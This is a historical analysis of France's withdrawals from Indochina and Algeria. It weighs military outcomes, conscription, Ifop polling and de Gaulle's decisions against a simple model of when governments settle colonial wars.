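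Mendès France regarded the announcement as a bargaining asset. In *Broadcast speech by Pierre Mendès France (10 July 1954)*, delivered as he left for Geneva, he said that the announcement, reinforcements and a concentration of forces in Vietnam had strengthened France's military position. But the American ambassador, Dillon (1954), predicted in *The Ambassador in France (Dillon) to the Department of State* that the Assembly would approve the bill only if the lives of the Expeditionary Corps depended on it. He thought most deputies voting for it would do so to help bring the army home, and that the presence of conscripts would increase the pressure for a quick peace. If the Viet Minh saw this too, the threat cannot have frightened them much. It may have had more effect on French deputies, who would have had to vote on sending their constituents' sons without a settlement.

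The negotiators finished within hours of the deadline. Their agreement divided Vietnam at the 17th parallel, allowed 300 days for the two armies to move to their own side, and promised nationwide elections in two years. The Viet Minh had wanted elections within six months and an immediate French evacuation. It also had to leave large areas it controlled in the centre and south, to the dismay of many party members. Thomas, drawing on the historian Pierre Asselin, explains its restraint by the risk of American intervention, the need to keep Chinese and Soviet goodwill, and popular pressure in Vietnam to end the war, and does not mention French conscripts.

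Mendès France hoped to keep some influence throughout the region, including in communist Hanoi, because most French industrial investment was in the north. Little came of this. Ngo Dinh Diem, the new prime minister in the south, was hostile to France and had American backing, and the French army left in April 1956. The agreements offered France a poor exit, but few people there thought a better one was available. The Assembly approved them by 462 votes to 13, with 134 abstentions, and 58 per cent of those Ifop polled said the ceasefire terms were the best France could have hoped for in the circumstances.

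### Whether France lost its will or lost the war

Much evidence supports Mack's view that France ran out of political support for the war before it ran out of means. Public support had almost disappeared before Dien Bien Phu, the planners already favoured talks, and France had a large reserve of conscripts it had never used in the war. The Pentagon Papers judged that the battle mattered mainly for its psychological and political effect on the French. Thomas notes that French and allied Vietnamese forces had almost broken the communist resistance in the far south of Vietnam.

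Loss of public support alone does not explain the timing of the withdrawal. By 1949 more than twice as many people wanted to end the war as wanted to continue it, yet instead of leaving or reducing its effort, France nearly doubled the Expeditionary Corps between 1948 and 1954. France's military position worsened over those years. By August 1953 the State Department had concluded that the Viet Minh held the strategic initiative. After Dien Bien Phu the French shortened their lines in the northern delta, and their envoy in Saigon later claimed that they might have lost Hanoi after another month of fighting. The retreat was real, but the historian Pierre Grosser suspects that French commanders exaggerated the danger to force Mendès France's hand, so the envoy's claim needs some caution.

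France lost the war in the north, and that defeat explains when and on what terms it left better than public opinion does. Its unwillingness to send conscripts helped limit how large a defeat it could absorb. The government had given up on outright victory before the battle of Dien Bien Phu, largely because years of fighting had not brought victory closer, so its loss of will was partly a result of military failure.

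In the model, this is the case where h, the yearly chance of victory, approaches zero. The value of continuing the war becomes −c/r. V drops out of the formula, so however much the colony is worth, a government that cannot win should accept almost any terms, unless more fighting would improve them. Navarre's strategy relied on fighting for better terms, but after Dien Bien Phu it is hard to argue that waiting had helped. A low chance of victory cannot explain withdrawal where the army had already suppressed the insurgents, as in Kenya.

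The long delay between the change in opinion and the withdrawal also suggests that a majority against a war puts little pressure on a government if few voters are personally affected. Most of the soldiers came from families with little or no say in French elections. Ending the war became urgent only after the defeat. In the summer of 1954, 77 per cent of respondents told Ifop that Indochina was the problem the government had to solve first. American aid also spared French taxpayers part of the cost in the later years, so it is impossible to tell from this war alone how much of the delay was due to who the soldiers were and how much was due to the aid.

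## Algeria: suppressing the insurgency and negotiating independence

The Algerian revolt began on 1 November 1954, less than four months after the Geneva settlement. According to Peterson's *Myth-Busting French Counterinsurgency* (2015), many of the officers who planned the campaign against the revolt had lost at Dien Bien Phu. He argues that they wrote about their methods partly to justify them to sceptical politicians and a distrustful public, so their claims of success warrant some caution.

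The army was trained and equipped for a European war, and it did badly for the first two years. Médard puts its initial strength at 50,000 men, of whom fewer than 15,000 were fit for operations. Noulens, in *The French Army's ability to adapt*, describes operations in which tanks and artillery helped to recover a few weapons and arrest a handful of suspects. By August 1956 conscripts had increased the force about ninefold, but the ALN was still growing and could field units of more than a hundred men.

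### How the army gained the upper hand

The FLN brought the war to Algiers on 30 September 1956, when three women planted bombs in the city. In January 1957 the government gave the army police powers there, with General Jacques Massu commanding 4,600 paratroopers. They broke a general strike that the FLN had timed to coincide with a United Nations debate, and by the autumn they had dismantled the bombing networks, using torture widely. Country Studies, a US Library of Congress series, judges that the FLN still gained from the battle by showing that it could strike at the centre of French Algeria and rally Muslims in the cities.

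Closing the borders probably did more to weaken the ALN, which trained and equipped units in newly independent Tunisia and Morocco before sending them into Algeria. The army fenced the Moroccan border first. In June 1957 it began building the Morice Line, a similar barrier facing Tunisia, named after the defence minister André Morice. The army knew that determined men could get through it. The line had a 2.5-metre electrified fence with mines along its edges, and a device that showed exactly where someone had cut or lifted the wire. Mobile troops then went there and hunted the group down with dogs, radar and infrared equipment. Noulens gives the line's length as 280 kilometres and Country Studies as 320. The 450 kilometres given in *1958 A new Republic at war*, on the French defence ministry's history site Chemins de mémoire, probably includes other stretches of fence.

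In May 1957, about 1,000 weapons a month were reaching the ALN across the Tunisian border. By early 1958, according to Chemins de mémoire, this had fallen to 100 a month. The ALN then tried to break through in large groups. By Médard's count, it lost 4,000 men and 4,500 weapons between January and May 1958, while about 1,000 French soldiers died. The last and biggest of these battles, near Souk-Ahras, involved more than 1,000 ALN fighters.

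The border war also hurt France diplomatically. On 8 February 1958 French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, hitting a market and a school and killing about 70 people. Tunisia took the matter to the United Nations, and France had to accept British and American mediation.

Inside Algeria, a French intelligence operation led by Captain Paul-Alain Léger persuaded Colonel Amirouche, the ALN commander in Kabylia, that double agents had infiltrated his units. He began a purge that spread to other regions and continued into 1961. Estimates of the dead range from 7,000 to 15,000. In *Complots et purges dans l'armée de libération algérienne (1958-1961)*, the historian Ageron (1998) concluded that the purges often decimated the officers and demoralised the men.

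The army also emptied much of the countryside. It declared prohibited zones and moved the inhabitants, mostly from the mountains, into guarded camps on the plains, where living conditions were poor and many could not resume their old livelihoods. Troops destroyed hundreds of abandoned villages and the crops and orchards of many others. Country Studies finds that resettlement had little apparent strategic effect. That may understate its effect, since guerrillas who depended on villages for food must have suffered when the villages emptied. But *La situation militaire* (1960), an article in the left-wing weekly Tribune socialiste, reported that FLN political cells often managed to infiltrate the camps and gradually regain control.

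Locally raised auxiliaries helped the army identify insurgents. They included harkis attached to French regiments, village self-defence groups, guards for rural administrative posts and shepherds who worked as trackers. Noulens puts their number at about 200,000 by 1960. Officers took such figures as evidence that most Muslims would support France if the FLN did not terrorise them. Elsenhans (2014), in *Guerre française en Algérie*, points out that if the army had recruited more Algerians than the FLN ever had fighters, it was hard to explain how the smaller force could intimidate a whole population that preferred the larger one.

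Until the end of 1958 much of the army was in fixed garrisons, each responsible for its own sector. General Maurice Challe, the new commander, launched an offensive in February 1959. He concentrated his mobile reserves, mainly paratroopers and the Foreign Legion, against one ALN stronghold at a time, moving from west to east. Helicopters carried troops onto high ground, sparing them a long climb before fighting. When the reserves moved on, pursuit commandos stayed behind to track the surviving groups, living in the field as the guerrillas did. *Le plan Challe*, an article in the *Revue Historique des Armées*, says that each of the 75 operational sectors formed its own pursuit commando. Garrison troops and local recruits then tried to stop the ALN from returning.

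Estimates of ALN strength vary widely, partly because some include part-time partisans or units abroad.

| Date | ALN strength | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1956 | 20,000 (7,000 soldiers, 13,000 partisans) | FLN conference at Soummam, cited by Chemins de mémoire |
| August 1957 | 90,000 (50,000 soldiers, 40,000 partisans) | FLN leader Abane Ramdane, cited by Chemins de mémoire |
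| 1957 | Nearly 40,000, over 30,000 of them abroad | Country Studies |
| 1958 | 50,000, including 30,000 in Algeria and 10,000 on the borders | Historian Guy Pervillé, cited by Chemins de mémoire; the parts do not add up to the total |
| 1958 | About 46,000 | Médard |
| March 1960 | About 22,000 in Algeria, with about 30,000 abroad | Médard |

Abane had reason to exaggerate his number, so the fall after 1957 may be smaller than it looks. The trend in losses is clearer. Médard reports that rebel losses doubled from 16,500 in 1956 to 33,000 in 1957, while violent acts by the rebels fell by a quarter in 1957. By mid-1960 the French staff in Algiers claimed that the guerrillas had lost half their equipment.

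### Whether the offensive had won the war

Tachikawa (2017) notes that some writers consider France the military winner, because it had almost destroyed the ALN inside Algeria by 1960. *Le plan Challe* makes the more limited claim that the ALN there lost over half its strength and survived only because the offensive was interrupted and France sent its paratroop brigades home after the generals' revolt of April 1961.

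*Tribune socialiste* gave a very different account in June 1960. It accepted that Challe had broken up the large ALN bands, but reported that they had scattered into groups of roughly six to twenty men, who could hide in villages more easily. It also reported that the FLN was regaining control of districts the army had cleared in the spring of 1959, and that the guerrillas were replacing lost weapons through captures and desertions. The paper opposed the war and relied on unnamed officers, but the problem it described was the one Challe's garrisons and commandos were meant to prevent.

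Médard's figures for the offensive give some support to both accounts. Taken literally, they mean that the ALN lost almost 48,000 men and recruited about 24,000 to replace them, and that another year at the same rate would have destroyed it. But the army could hardly have kept up that rate once few large bands were left to attack.

The evidence best supports the view that the ALN could no longer threaten French control, but that France would have needed a large army to keep it that way. Time, the American news magazine, reported in the war's sixth year that the rebels were at a low ebb, yet 20,000 fighters in Tunisia were still tying up 35,000 French troops along the Morice Line. France would have had to keep those troops there even if it had destroyed every rebel band inside Algeria.

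The timing also counts against the claim that the offensive was cut short. Challe had been attacking for seven months when the French president offered Algeria self-determination, and the paratroopers stayed for another year and a half. Meanwhile, the prospect of independence was itself weakening the French position. Peterson studied the records of one supposedly pacified district, Bordj Menaïel, and found that Algerians had used the army's clinics, youth clubs and self-defence companies selectively. By 1961, as independence looked increasingly likely, these programmes had all but collapsed.

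### What the army could not suppress

The FLN's political organisation was growing while its guerrillas were losing. On 19 September 1958 it proclaimed the Provisional Government of the Algerian Republic (GPRA) in exile, under Ferhat Abbas, a well-known moderate. Arab governments and China recognised it within days, and the Soviet Union gave it de facto recognition in 1960. The GPRA did not need to hold ground in Algeria to keep its embassies or to have friendly states speak for it at the United Nations.

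Support in the cities had survived too. In December 1960, during a visit by the French president, settlers rioted in Algiers and large Muslim crowds came out in response, many carrying FLN flags. The Service historique de la Défense's *Inventaire de la sous-série 1 H*, the catalogue of the army's Algerian archives, dates the demonstrations in Algiers to 9–14 December. More than a hundred people died across Algeria, most of them Muslims. The army had destroyed the FLN's network in Algiers three years earlier, so it was hard to argue that terror alone had brought out the crowds. On 19 December the UN General Assembly recognised Algeria's right to self-determination and independence.

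### De Gaulle's decision

Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958 after soldiers and settlers in Algiers rebelled against the government. He combined military pressure with reform. In October he announced the Constantine Plan for economic development. According to Rungis's *Le plan de Constantine* (1960), the plan aimed to double Algeria's income in eight or nine years, and its first eighteen months were half a success economically and a failure politically. On 23 October de Gaulle also offered the rebels a "peace of the brave", in effect an honourable surrender, but their provisional government (GPRA) refused it.

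De Gaulle's diplomacy had a similar aim. *De Gaulle et l'Algérie* (Durez, 2021) describes his proposal that France, Britain and the United States jointly direct Western strategy worldwide, which would have committed the Americans to supporting France in North Africa. When they declined, he withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command. President Eisenhower called this blackmail in August 1959 and refused to give way. France had little leverage because it had four divisions in Europe and sixteen in Algeria, and needed American protection during the Berlin crisis.

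De Gaulle changed policy on 16 September 1959, announcing that Algerians would choose between secession, complete integration with France, and self-government "in close union" with France. He plainly preferred the last. Durez attributes the timing mainly to pressure from abroad. In August, de Gaulle had told his prime minister, Michel Debré, that they had to think of the United Nations. The war was also endangering France's relations with its African territories, which were moving towards independence.

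Money also mattered. Médard puts military spending in Algeria at 54 billion new francs, all from the French budget. That is about two and a half times what France itself had paid for Indochina, without adjusting for inflation. At a press conference in April 1961, de Gaulle said that Algeria cost France more than it brought in, and that decolonisation was in France's interest and was therefore its policy. He had already decided to negotiate, so this was partly a public justification.

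De Gaulle's reasoning about population seems to date from before the 1959 speech. Alain Peyrefitte, later one of his ministers, recorded him saying in March 1959 that integration would bring a fast-growing Muslim population into France as equal citizens, and that his own village of Colombey-les-Deux-Églises would become "Colombey-les-Deux-Mosquées". Peyrefitte published the conversation only in 1994, so the exact wording is uncertain. Others shared the objection to integration. According to Elsenhans, French political and business leaders ruled out full assimilation from the start of the war, and very few people wanted to pay for extending French social benefits to Algeria's Muslims.

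Elsenhans adds that the war kept France from maintaining a modern army, and that colonies contributed little to a country's military standing once nuclear weapons existed, because nobody would risk nuclear war over them. Even Saharan oil was a weaker reason to stay than it appeared. France had confirmed usable reserves in 1956, but by 1959 European demand was too low, and French buyers mostly wanted heavy fuel oil, while Saharan crude was light.

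In the model, these are reasons for a high holding cost, g, or a low benefit, b. Several of them predate the September speech, so the explanation does not rely only on hindsight.

Historians disagree about what de Gaulle wanted in 1958. Durez reports that most of them, including Ageron, Pervillé and Julian Jackson, think he had given up on integration but hoped to avoid a complete break through some form of association. Pervillé goes further, saying de Gaulle already expected Algeria to separate from France one day. Irwin Wall argues that he tried until the end to preserve French sovereignty. The Algerian historians Bensilette and Belkacem believe he first thought he could keep Algeria by destroying the ALN and carrying out reforms. Elsenhans thinks the question cannot be answered, because de Gaulle did not know which solution the Algerians would accept.

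Wall's strongest evidence is the long effort to win American support, which would make little sense if de Gaulle had meant from the start to grant full independence. But that effort is equally consistent with a plan for association. The events of January 1960 are harder to reconcile with Wall's argument. Settlers put up barricades in Algiers, and almost all the military leaders urged a compromise. This gave de Gaulle a good excuse to abandon self-determination, but he reaffirmed it. He probably accepted independence because he lost his preferred alternatives one after another, rather than because he was following a plan or giving in to a single pressure.

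### From Melun to Évian

In June 1960 Si Salah, who commanded the ALN in the region around Algiers, secretly visited de Gaulle in Paris to discuss a separate ceasefire. His visit was perhaps the best evidence that the Challe offensive had worked. Four days later de Gaulle publicly invited the GPRA to talks, and the separate ceasefire never took place. Supporters of French Algeria later accused him of wasting a chance to split the ALN, though one regional commander probably could not have ended the war.

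The talks with the GPRA opened at Melun, near Paris, on 25 June and failed within days. The French would discuss only a ceasefire, while the Algerian envoys wanted political negotiations between equals. In November de Gaulle spoke of an "Algerian Republic" that would exist one day. Durez sees this as de Gaulle's second turning point, after which he accepted direct negotiations with the FLN. These negotiations began at Évian, on Lake Geneva, in May 1961, and broke down largely because France wanted to keep the Sahara. De Gaulle gave up that demand in September.

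The two sides signed the Evian Accords on 18 March 1962, and the ceasefire began at noon the next day. *Connaître les accords d'Evian* (2018) describes them as 93 sheets containing a ceasefire agreement and several political declarations. The table lists what France obtained.

| Subject | Terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mers el-Kébir naval base | Fifteen-year lease, renewable | French navy left in early 1968 |
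| Nuclear and rocket test sites in the Sahara | French use for five years | France used them until 1967 |
| Sahara oil | Existing concessions kept; French firms preferred for new permits for six years | Algeria took 51 per cent of French oil companies' holdings in February 1971 |
| French troops | Cut to 80,000 within a year of the independence vote; the rest to leave within two more | Gone by mid-1964, apart from the bases |
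| Settlers | Civil rights for three years before choosing a nationality; protection of property | Most left in 1962; Algeria nationalised remaining settler farmland in October 1963 |

The test sites were probably the most useful part of the withdrawal terms for France. It carried out eleven underground nuclear tests there after independence, and it had opened a new site in the Pacific by the time its five years of access ended. The oil provisions lasted almost nine years. In return, France promised to keep aid at about the existing level for three years, so withdrawal did not immediately end its spending on Algeria.

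Military success did little to improve these terms. France's offer became more generous between Melun and Évian, even though the ALN inside Algeria was still weak. The FLN could wait because its army abroad was safe and de Gaulle had publicly accepted that an Algerian state would exist. De Gaulle also wanted to settle quickly. Weakening the insurgents raises L only if they need a settlement more urgently than the government does.

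### The harkis and the settlers

Some harkis began changing sides before the ceasefire. Ageron (2000) reports that desertions among auxiliaries rose from 265 in one quarter of 1961 to 872 in the first quarter of 1962. Many took their weapons to the ALN, so the army began disarming the units it trusted least. Even if the force had shrunk by half since 1960, fewer than 1 per cent deserted in that quarter. This is much less hedging than we might expect from the earlier model of loyalists. Harkis served on short contracts, so they could leave without deserting, but many had probably also compromised themselves too far for the FLN to forgive them.

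The Évian accords promised that nobody would suffer for what they had done during the war. French troops were still in Algeria during the killings of harkis in the summer of 1962, but the government had ordered them not to intervene without authorisation. In May 1962 ministers had also forbidden officers to bring harkis to France on their own initiative and threatened to punish those who did. Tens of thousands of harkis and family members still reached France, some with the help of officers who disobeyed, and the state put many of them in camps.

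Most settlers left within months. The OAS, an underground organisation of soldiers and settlers opposed to independence, responded to the ceasefire with bombings and murders, which destroyed much of the remaining trust between the communities. On 5 July 1962 armed Algerians killed several hundred Europeans in Oran while French troops stayed in their barracks for hours. Well over half a million people crossed to France that year, far more than the government had planned for.

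A government that counted all these losses would have placed a lower value on its exit offer. The French government had to pay to house and employ the settlers, who were citizens and voters, but it avoided much of the cost of protecting the harkis by leaving most of them behind.

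## Conscription, casualties and public opinion in the Algerian War

The French side lost almost 93,000 soldiers in Indochina without sending any conscripts. In Algeria it lost about a quarter as many, but conscripts made up most of the army, so many more voters had a relative in the war. Merom's theory suggests that dependence on citizen soldiers makes a democracy give up a war. If so, the effect should be visible in French public opinion on Algeria.

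### Longer service and recalled men

Frenchmen owed twelve months of military service under a law of 1946 and eighteen months from 1950. In August 1955 FLN fighters killed more than a hundred settlers and Muslims around Constantine in eastern Algeria, and Edgar Faure's government decided it needed more troops. It recalled civilians who had done their service in 1952–53 and kept in uniform men who had joined in early 1954 and expected to go home soon (Quemeneur, 2021, *Parancsmegtagadók az algériai háborúban (1954–1962)*).

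An election in January 1956 brought in the Socialist leader Guy Mollet, whose coalition had campaigned for a negotiated peace. After settlers rioted against him in Algiers on 6 February, he backed the war instead. In March parliament voted him special powers, with Communist support. His government recalled nearly 100,000 former conscripts, according to Médard, and kept serving conscripts in the army well beyond their legal term. Laribi, in *Conscripts in the Algerian War*, puts the new length of service at 27 months, and Médard puts it at nearly 28.

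According to the text of the national war memorial in Paris, as reproduced in *Mémorial national* on the private website alger-roi.fr, 1,343,000 conscripts and recalled men served in Algeria, Tunisia or Morocco, alongside 405,000 career soldiers and volunteers. Laribi writes that 400,000 to 470,000 conscripts were stationed in Algeria at any one time between 1956 and 1962. That is about the size of the whole French army there, so her figure probably includes professional soldiers.

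France recruited 250,000 to 300,000 men a year, so probably more than half of those called up during the war went to North Africa. Nearly every French family must have had a son, cousin or neighbour among them. Conscripts guarded the border fences, taught in village schools and searched for the FLN's political organisers. Some served in the paratroop units that fought the Battle of Algiers.

The *Mémorial des Calvadosiens morts pour la France entre 1952 et 1962*, a roll of honour from the local veterans' office, ONAC du Calvados, puts French military deaths in North Africa at over 23,000 among 1.7 million soldiers. Two thirds died in combat and the rest in accidents. Médard reports similar proportions for Algeria.

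By these figures, about one soldier in 75 died, and about one in 110 died in combat. The risk for conscripts was probably lower, because paratroopers and the Foreign Legion led most of the offensives. Most conscripts' families therefore faced a small risk of losing a son, but were almost certain to go without him and his wages for more than two years.

### Protesters, evaders and deserters

The first protests came from men who had already served once and were recalled. Quemeneur counted 49 incidents between 1 September and 23 October 1955, including 13 demonstrations. Many took place as the men were leaving by train or lorry. At Rouen in October, townspeople joined a mutiny at the Richepanse barracks and the crowd wrecked the building.

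The government sent all the recalled men home before the end of the year. Quemeneur therefore thinks the movement partly achieved its aim and helped bring down Faure's government. The concession may have been smaller than it looks, because the men had only been recalled for six months, according to Rodionoff in *L'insoumission pendant la guerre d'Algérie*.

Mollet's recalls provoked a larger movement. Quemeneur counted more than 300 incidents between April and July 1956, over 200 of them demonstrations, and the interior minister admitted that recalled men had caused trouble on a fifth of the trains. On 12 June, 150 recalled men repeatedly pulled the alarm on the train from Quimper to Paris, according to CGT Finistère's *Mémoire Vivante No22* (2023), a trade union's local history. On another Breton line, a large escort of gendarmes got the train to Brest on time. The union acknowledges that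 all the men went, willingly or not.

This time the government did not give way, and it punished protesters more harshly than in 1955. The protesters also lacked a strong party to lead them, since the Socialists were running the war and the Communists mostly kept to legal opposition.

Individual refusal was rare. Quemeneur used military archives to count 10,831 draft evaders, who did not report when called up, 886 deserters, who left their units illegally, and 420 conscientious objectors, who refused to carry weapons or wear uniform. He compares this total of about 12,000 with the 1.2 million men mobilised for Algeria, a ratio of about 1 per cent. New Lines Magazine's *The French Soldiers Who Disobeyed Orders in Algeria* attributes a higher estimate of about 15,000 to him, without explaining the difference.

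Even a figure of 1 per cent overstates how common refusal was. Most of the men who refused never joined the army, so they are better compared with everyone called up, including those who would have served outside Algeria. Rodionoff puts evasion at three to five men per thousand on that basis. Deserters and objectors together came to about one in 900 of the men sent to Algeria. Almost as many Algerian auxiliaries deserted in the first three months of 1962 as French soldiers did in the entire war.

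Rodionoff, using Quemeneur's research, estimates that about 800 of the 10,000 evaders were protesting against the war, many of them Communists. Evasion among men of European origin was lower during the years of heaviest fighting than in 1954, when the war began only in November. His yearly figures for this group fell from 1,500 in 1954 to 1,250 in 1955, stayed level or declined slightly until 1960, and then rose to 1,724 in 1961 and over 2,000 in 1962.

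Draft evaders risked up to a year in prison. Alban Liechti, the first conscript to refuse openly to bear arms against the Algerians, was imprisoned for more than four years. Families also expected their sons to serve. Rodionoff and Laribi both stress the influence of fathers and grandfathers who had fought in the world wars. Rémi Serre, a farmer's son who later campaigned against war, told New Lines Magazine that he had considered deserting but that it would have disgraced his family. In May 1959 the Communist leader Maurice Thorez told party members to stop refusing orders, ending the only refusal campaign backed by a large party.

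The archives do not record quieter acts of disobedience. Stanislas Hutin, a Jesuit student conscripted in 1954, fed prisoners at night and refused to take part in fighting, but he was neither a deserter nor a registered objector. Quemeneur believes such acts were much more common than the official cases, though nobody can count them.

Refusals to serve never left the army short of men. Evasion rose sharply in 1961 and 1962, after de Gaulle had decided to negotiate. Rodionoff attributes the rise partly to the generals' revolt of April 1961, which discredited the army among conscripts, and to the breakdown of discipline afterwards. Conscription may still have pushed France towards leaving Algeria, mainly by limiting what families and voters would accept.

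### What the pollsters asked

Ifop's *De 1955 à 1959, l'évolution de l'opinion sur la situation en Algérie* (2014) and *Accords d'Evian* reprint many of the institute's wartime polls. The table gives some of the main results in percentages, with the questions shortened.

| Date | Question | Yes, agree or satisfied | No, disagree or dissatisfied | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1956 | Would you agree to most conscripts going to Algeria if the government thought it necessary for peace? | 37 | 48 | 15 |
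| April 1956 | Would you accept higher taxes yourself for the same purpose? | 34 | 48 | 18 |
| January 1958 | Should the government seek talks with the rebel leaders to get a ceasefire? | 56 | 25 | 19 |
| August 1958 | Will France have to give Algeria political independence sooner or later? | 41 | 36 | 23 |
| February 1959 | The same question | 51 | 29 | 20 |
| February 1959 | Are you in favour of plans to negotiate with the FLN? | 52 | 27 | 21 |
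| 20 March 1962 | Are you satisfied with the Évian agreements? | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| 27 June 1962 | Do you want Algeria to become an independent state co-operating with France? | 74 | 6 | 20 |

French opinion changed only modestly in 1957, the year Ifop calls the turning point. In October 1955, 47 per cent wanted Algeria to remain a group of ordinary French departments and 26 per cent would accept a looser tie. By September 1957 the looser tie led by 40 per cent to 36. Independence was still unpopular in July 1957, when 18 per cent chose it and 70 per cent preferred one of two ways of keeping Algeria in the French Republic. The wording probably lowered support for independence, since the pollsters explained it as "completely abandoning" Algeria.

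The August 1958 result shows how many people thought independence was unavoidable, not how many wanted it. Ifop asked whether people agreed with those who said that France would have to grant it sooner or later. In the same month, 52 per cent said that integrating Algeria's nine million Muslims, with equal rights and duties, would be a good thing. More than a third of these respondents also expected independence eventually.

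Support for talks did not always mean support for talks with the FLN. In September 1957, 58 per cent of respondents said that France should negotiate only with freely elected representatives of all Algerians. In February 1959, a majority favoured talks even when the question named the FLN. Ifop reports that support for such talks had reached about three quarters by the spring of 1961, although it does not reprint the question. In a separate poll that May, 76 per cent thought the French government sincerely wanted an agreement, but this does not measure support for talks.

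### Casualties, service, taxes and indifference

The best evidence that conscription changed people's minds comes from Ifop polls in 1956, which asked what people would prefer if the situation became much worse and France had to choose between negotiating independence and using every military means. In April the two options were level at 39 per cent. By July, after three months of recalls and protests, negotiating independence led by 45 per cent to 23. The reprinted polls do not separate families with a son in Algeria from other families, so they cannot show the effect of conscription directly.

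A year later, after the six-month recalls had ended, the gap had nearly closed again, at 38 per cent to 36. We would expect this if the recalls had turned people against the war. But by July 1956, 45 per cent also thought the situation in Algeria had worsened over the previous six months, which could explain the shift equally well. Ifop had also changed the question by 1957, dropping the reference to negotiation and asking about "total" independence.

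Higher taxes were about as unpopular as further mobilisation. In April 1956, 48 per cent would not accept higher taxes themselves, 51 per cent opposed asking everyone to pay more, and 49 per cent opposed mobilising additional classes of men. When Ifop analysed attitudes to new taxes, sending conscripts and further mobilisation together, only 21 per cent were willing to accept all three, while 32 per cent rejected all three. If the situation got worse, nine in ten of those who accepted all three wanted to suppress the revolt without negotiation, whereas 68 per cent of those who rejected all three would have negotiated independence. Some people may have turned against the war because of the sacrifices it required, but others were surely unwilling to make sacrifices for a war they already opposed.

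Opinion on the war depended heavily on party sympathy. In July 1957 Ifop made respondents choose between independence and crushing the revolt. Communist sympathisers chose independence by 89 per cent to 2. Among Socialist sympathisers, whose party had sent the conscripts, 48 per cent chose crushing the revolt and 31 per cent chose independence. The sons of both groups faced the same call-up, so conscription alone cannot explain the difference.

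The polls do not show that military failure changed public opinion. In January 1958 only 11 per cent thought the situation had worsened over the previous six months, while 29 per cent thought it had improved. About half of those who saw an improvement credited French firmness and the military effort. Yet support for talks had risen from 45 per cent in September 1957 to 56 per cent. The January question mentioned a ceasefire, which may have made talks sound more attractive, but better news from the war evidently did not persuade most people that France should fight until it won. The number expecting independence also rose between August 1958 and February 1959 without any sense of disaster; in February, 62 per cent said the situation had not changed since de Gaulle came to power.

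Many French people also felt little attachment to the settlers France was partly fighting for. In May 1959, 38 per cent said they felt solidarity with the settlers and 38 per cent said they felt little or none. By early April 1962, 29 per cent felt solidarity and 53 per cent felt little or none. In an Ifop poll in August 1961, 69 per cent said they would not approve of having to contribute to compensation for settlers driven out of Algeria.

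Despite conscription, most people did not consider Algeria their main worry. Only 6 per cent named it as their most important personal problem in September 1957, and 3 per cent in January 1958. By February 1959 the figure had risen to 14 per cent, making Algeria the second most common answer.

The polls suggest that many voters put little value on keeping Algeria, so even moderate costs made them want a settlement. Fear of casualties may have been part of this, but Ifop's published questions do not isolate it. Conscription was also part of the cost of holding Algeria, g, as well as the cost of fighting, c, which Merom's theory does not capture. Destroying the ALN inside Algeria would have reduced the danger to conscripts, but France would still have needed a large garrison. Because the army relied on conscripts, that meant taking young men from their families for years to come.

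### Whether voters led de Gaulle

French public opinion shifted before government policy did. By February 1959 a majority accepted that Algeria would become independent and favoured negotiating with the FLN. De Gaulle offered self-determination in September 1959 and did not open talks with the FLN's provisional government until June 1960.

Voters put only limited pressure on de Gaulle, and he had considerable freedom to decide how quickly to move. Confidence that the government could settle the Algerian problem fell from 68 per cent in the summer of 1958 to 51 per cent that September, then held steady into 1959. In November 1961, 27 per cent thought de Gaulle too conciliatory towards the FLN, 23 per cent thought him not conciliatory enough, and 30 per cent thought he had it about right. Only 28 per cent believed that another policy could produce a lasting settlement, and they disagreed on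 what it should be.

De Gaulle also chose when to consult the voters. In the referendum of 8 January 1961, 75 per cent of valid votes approved a bill on Algerian self-determination and how Algeria would be governed until then. Ifop interprets the result as a vote of confidence in de Gaulle to solve the Algerian problem, which makes it an imperfect measure of support for independence.

The referendum of 8 April 1962 came after the ceasefire, and 90.7 per cent of valid votes were in favour. Voters decided whether to approve a bill on agreements and measures concerning Algeria, based on the government's declarations of 19 March. The question mentioned neither independence nor the FLN. The vote took place in France. Algeria voted separately on 1 July, when 99.72 per cent chose independence in co-operation with France. Ifop's retrospective misdates the Algerian vote to 8 June.

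Public opinion did follow de Gaulle in the final weeks. Approval of his Algerian policy rose from 64 per cent in February 1962 to 76 per cent on 27 March, just after the ceasefire and the day after he explained the agreements in a broadcast. Half of respondents still said that France could have reached the agreement sooner, while 22 per cent disagreed. But 45 per cent believed that France could not have reached it without him, while 30 per cent thought it could.

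The polls therefore suggest that by early 1959 de Gaulle could offer Algeria a way out without defying most voters in France, but they do not show that voters forced him to do it that year. Other evidence is needed to establish his reasons for acting when he did, including pressure from abroad and the cost of the army. The referendums then gave him a public mandate to use against the settlers and officers who accused him of giving away French territory.

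### Why British conscripts caused less trouble

Britain also used conscripts in Malaya, Kenya and Cyprus, but no protest movement like that of the recalled Frenchmen grew up around these campaigns. Length of service cannot explain much of the difference, because British National Service lasted two years from 1950, only about three months less than French service during the Algerian War.

Scale better explains the difference between the British and French experiences of conscription. British troop numbers in Malaya, Kenya and Cyprus did not all peak at once, but even the sum of the three peaks is only about a fifth of the French army in Algeria in August 1956. Many of the troops on the British side were also professionals or came from the colonies and the Commonwealth. Most British conscripts could expect to serve somewhere other than a colonial war.

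British losses were also much smaller. France lost about 3,000 soldiers a year in Algeria, more than Britain lost in the Kenya and Cyprus emergencies combined. British families had far less reason to connect National Service with the fate of a particular colony, and British governments did not have to recall nearly 100,000 former conscripts from civilian life to sustain these campaigns.

Conscription may have affected British withdrawal differently, because Britain was ending it. The government decided in 1957 to end National Service, and a smaller professional army would have had fewer men to spare for colonial garrisons. This probably made it harder to keep a colony even after the army had defeated the revolt there. Discontent among conscripts cannot explain why Britain gave up Kenya, because the last conscripts joined in 1960 and left in 1963, before Kenya became independent that December.

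## French army revolts over Algeria, 1958 to 1962

Between 1958 and 1962, soldiers, settlers or both revolted four times to try to prevent the French government from giving up Algeria. In April 1961, rebel generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from negotiating with the FLN. French conscripts rarely refused to fight in Algeria, and their best-known act of disobedience was against these generals.

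### What the officers believed

Grau (2016), in *From Counter-Insurgents to Right Wing Terrorists*, traces the revolts to Indochina. Many officers who had lost there blamed the Fourth Republic, the unstable parliamentary regime that had governed France since 1946, and contrasted its quarrels with the unity of the Viet Minh. They concluded that the Viet Minh had better techniques for controlling people, and that France could win in Algeria by copying them. They gave little thought to how colonial rule had made the communists popular.

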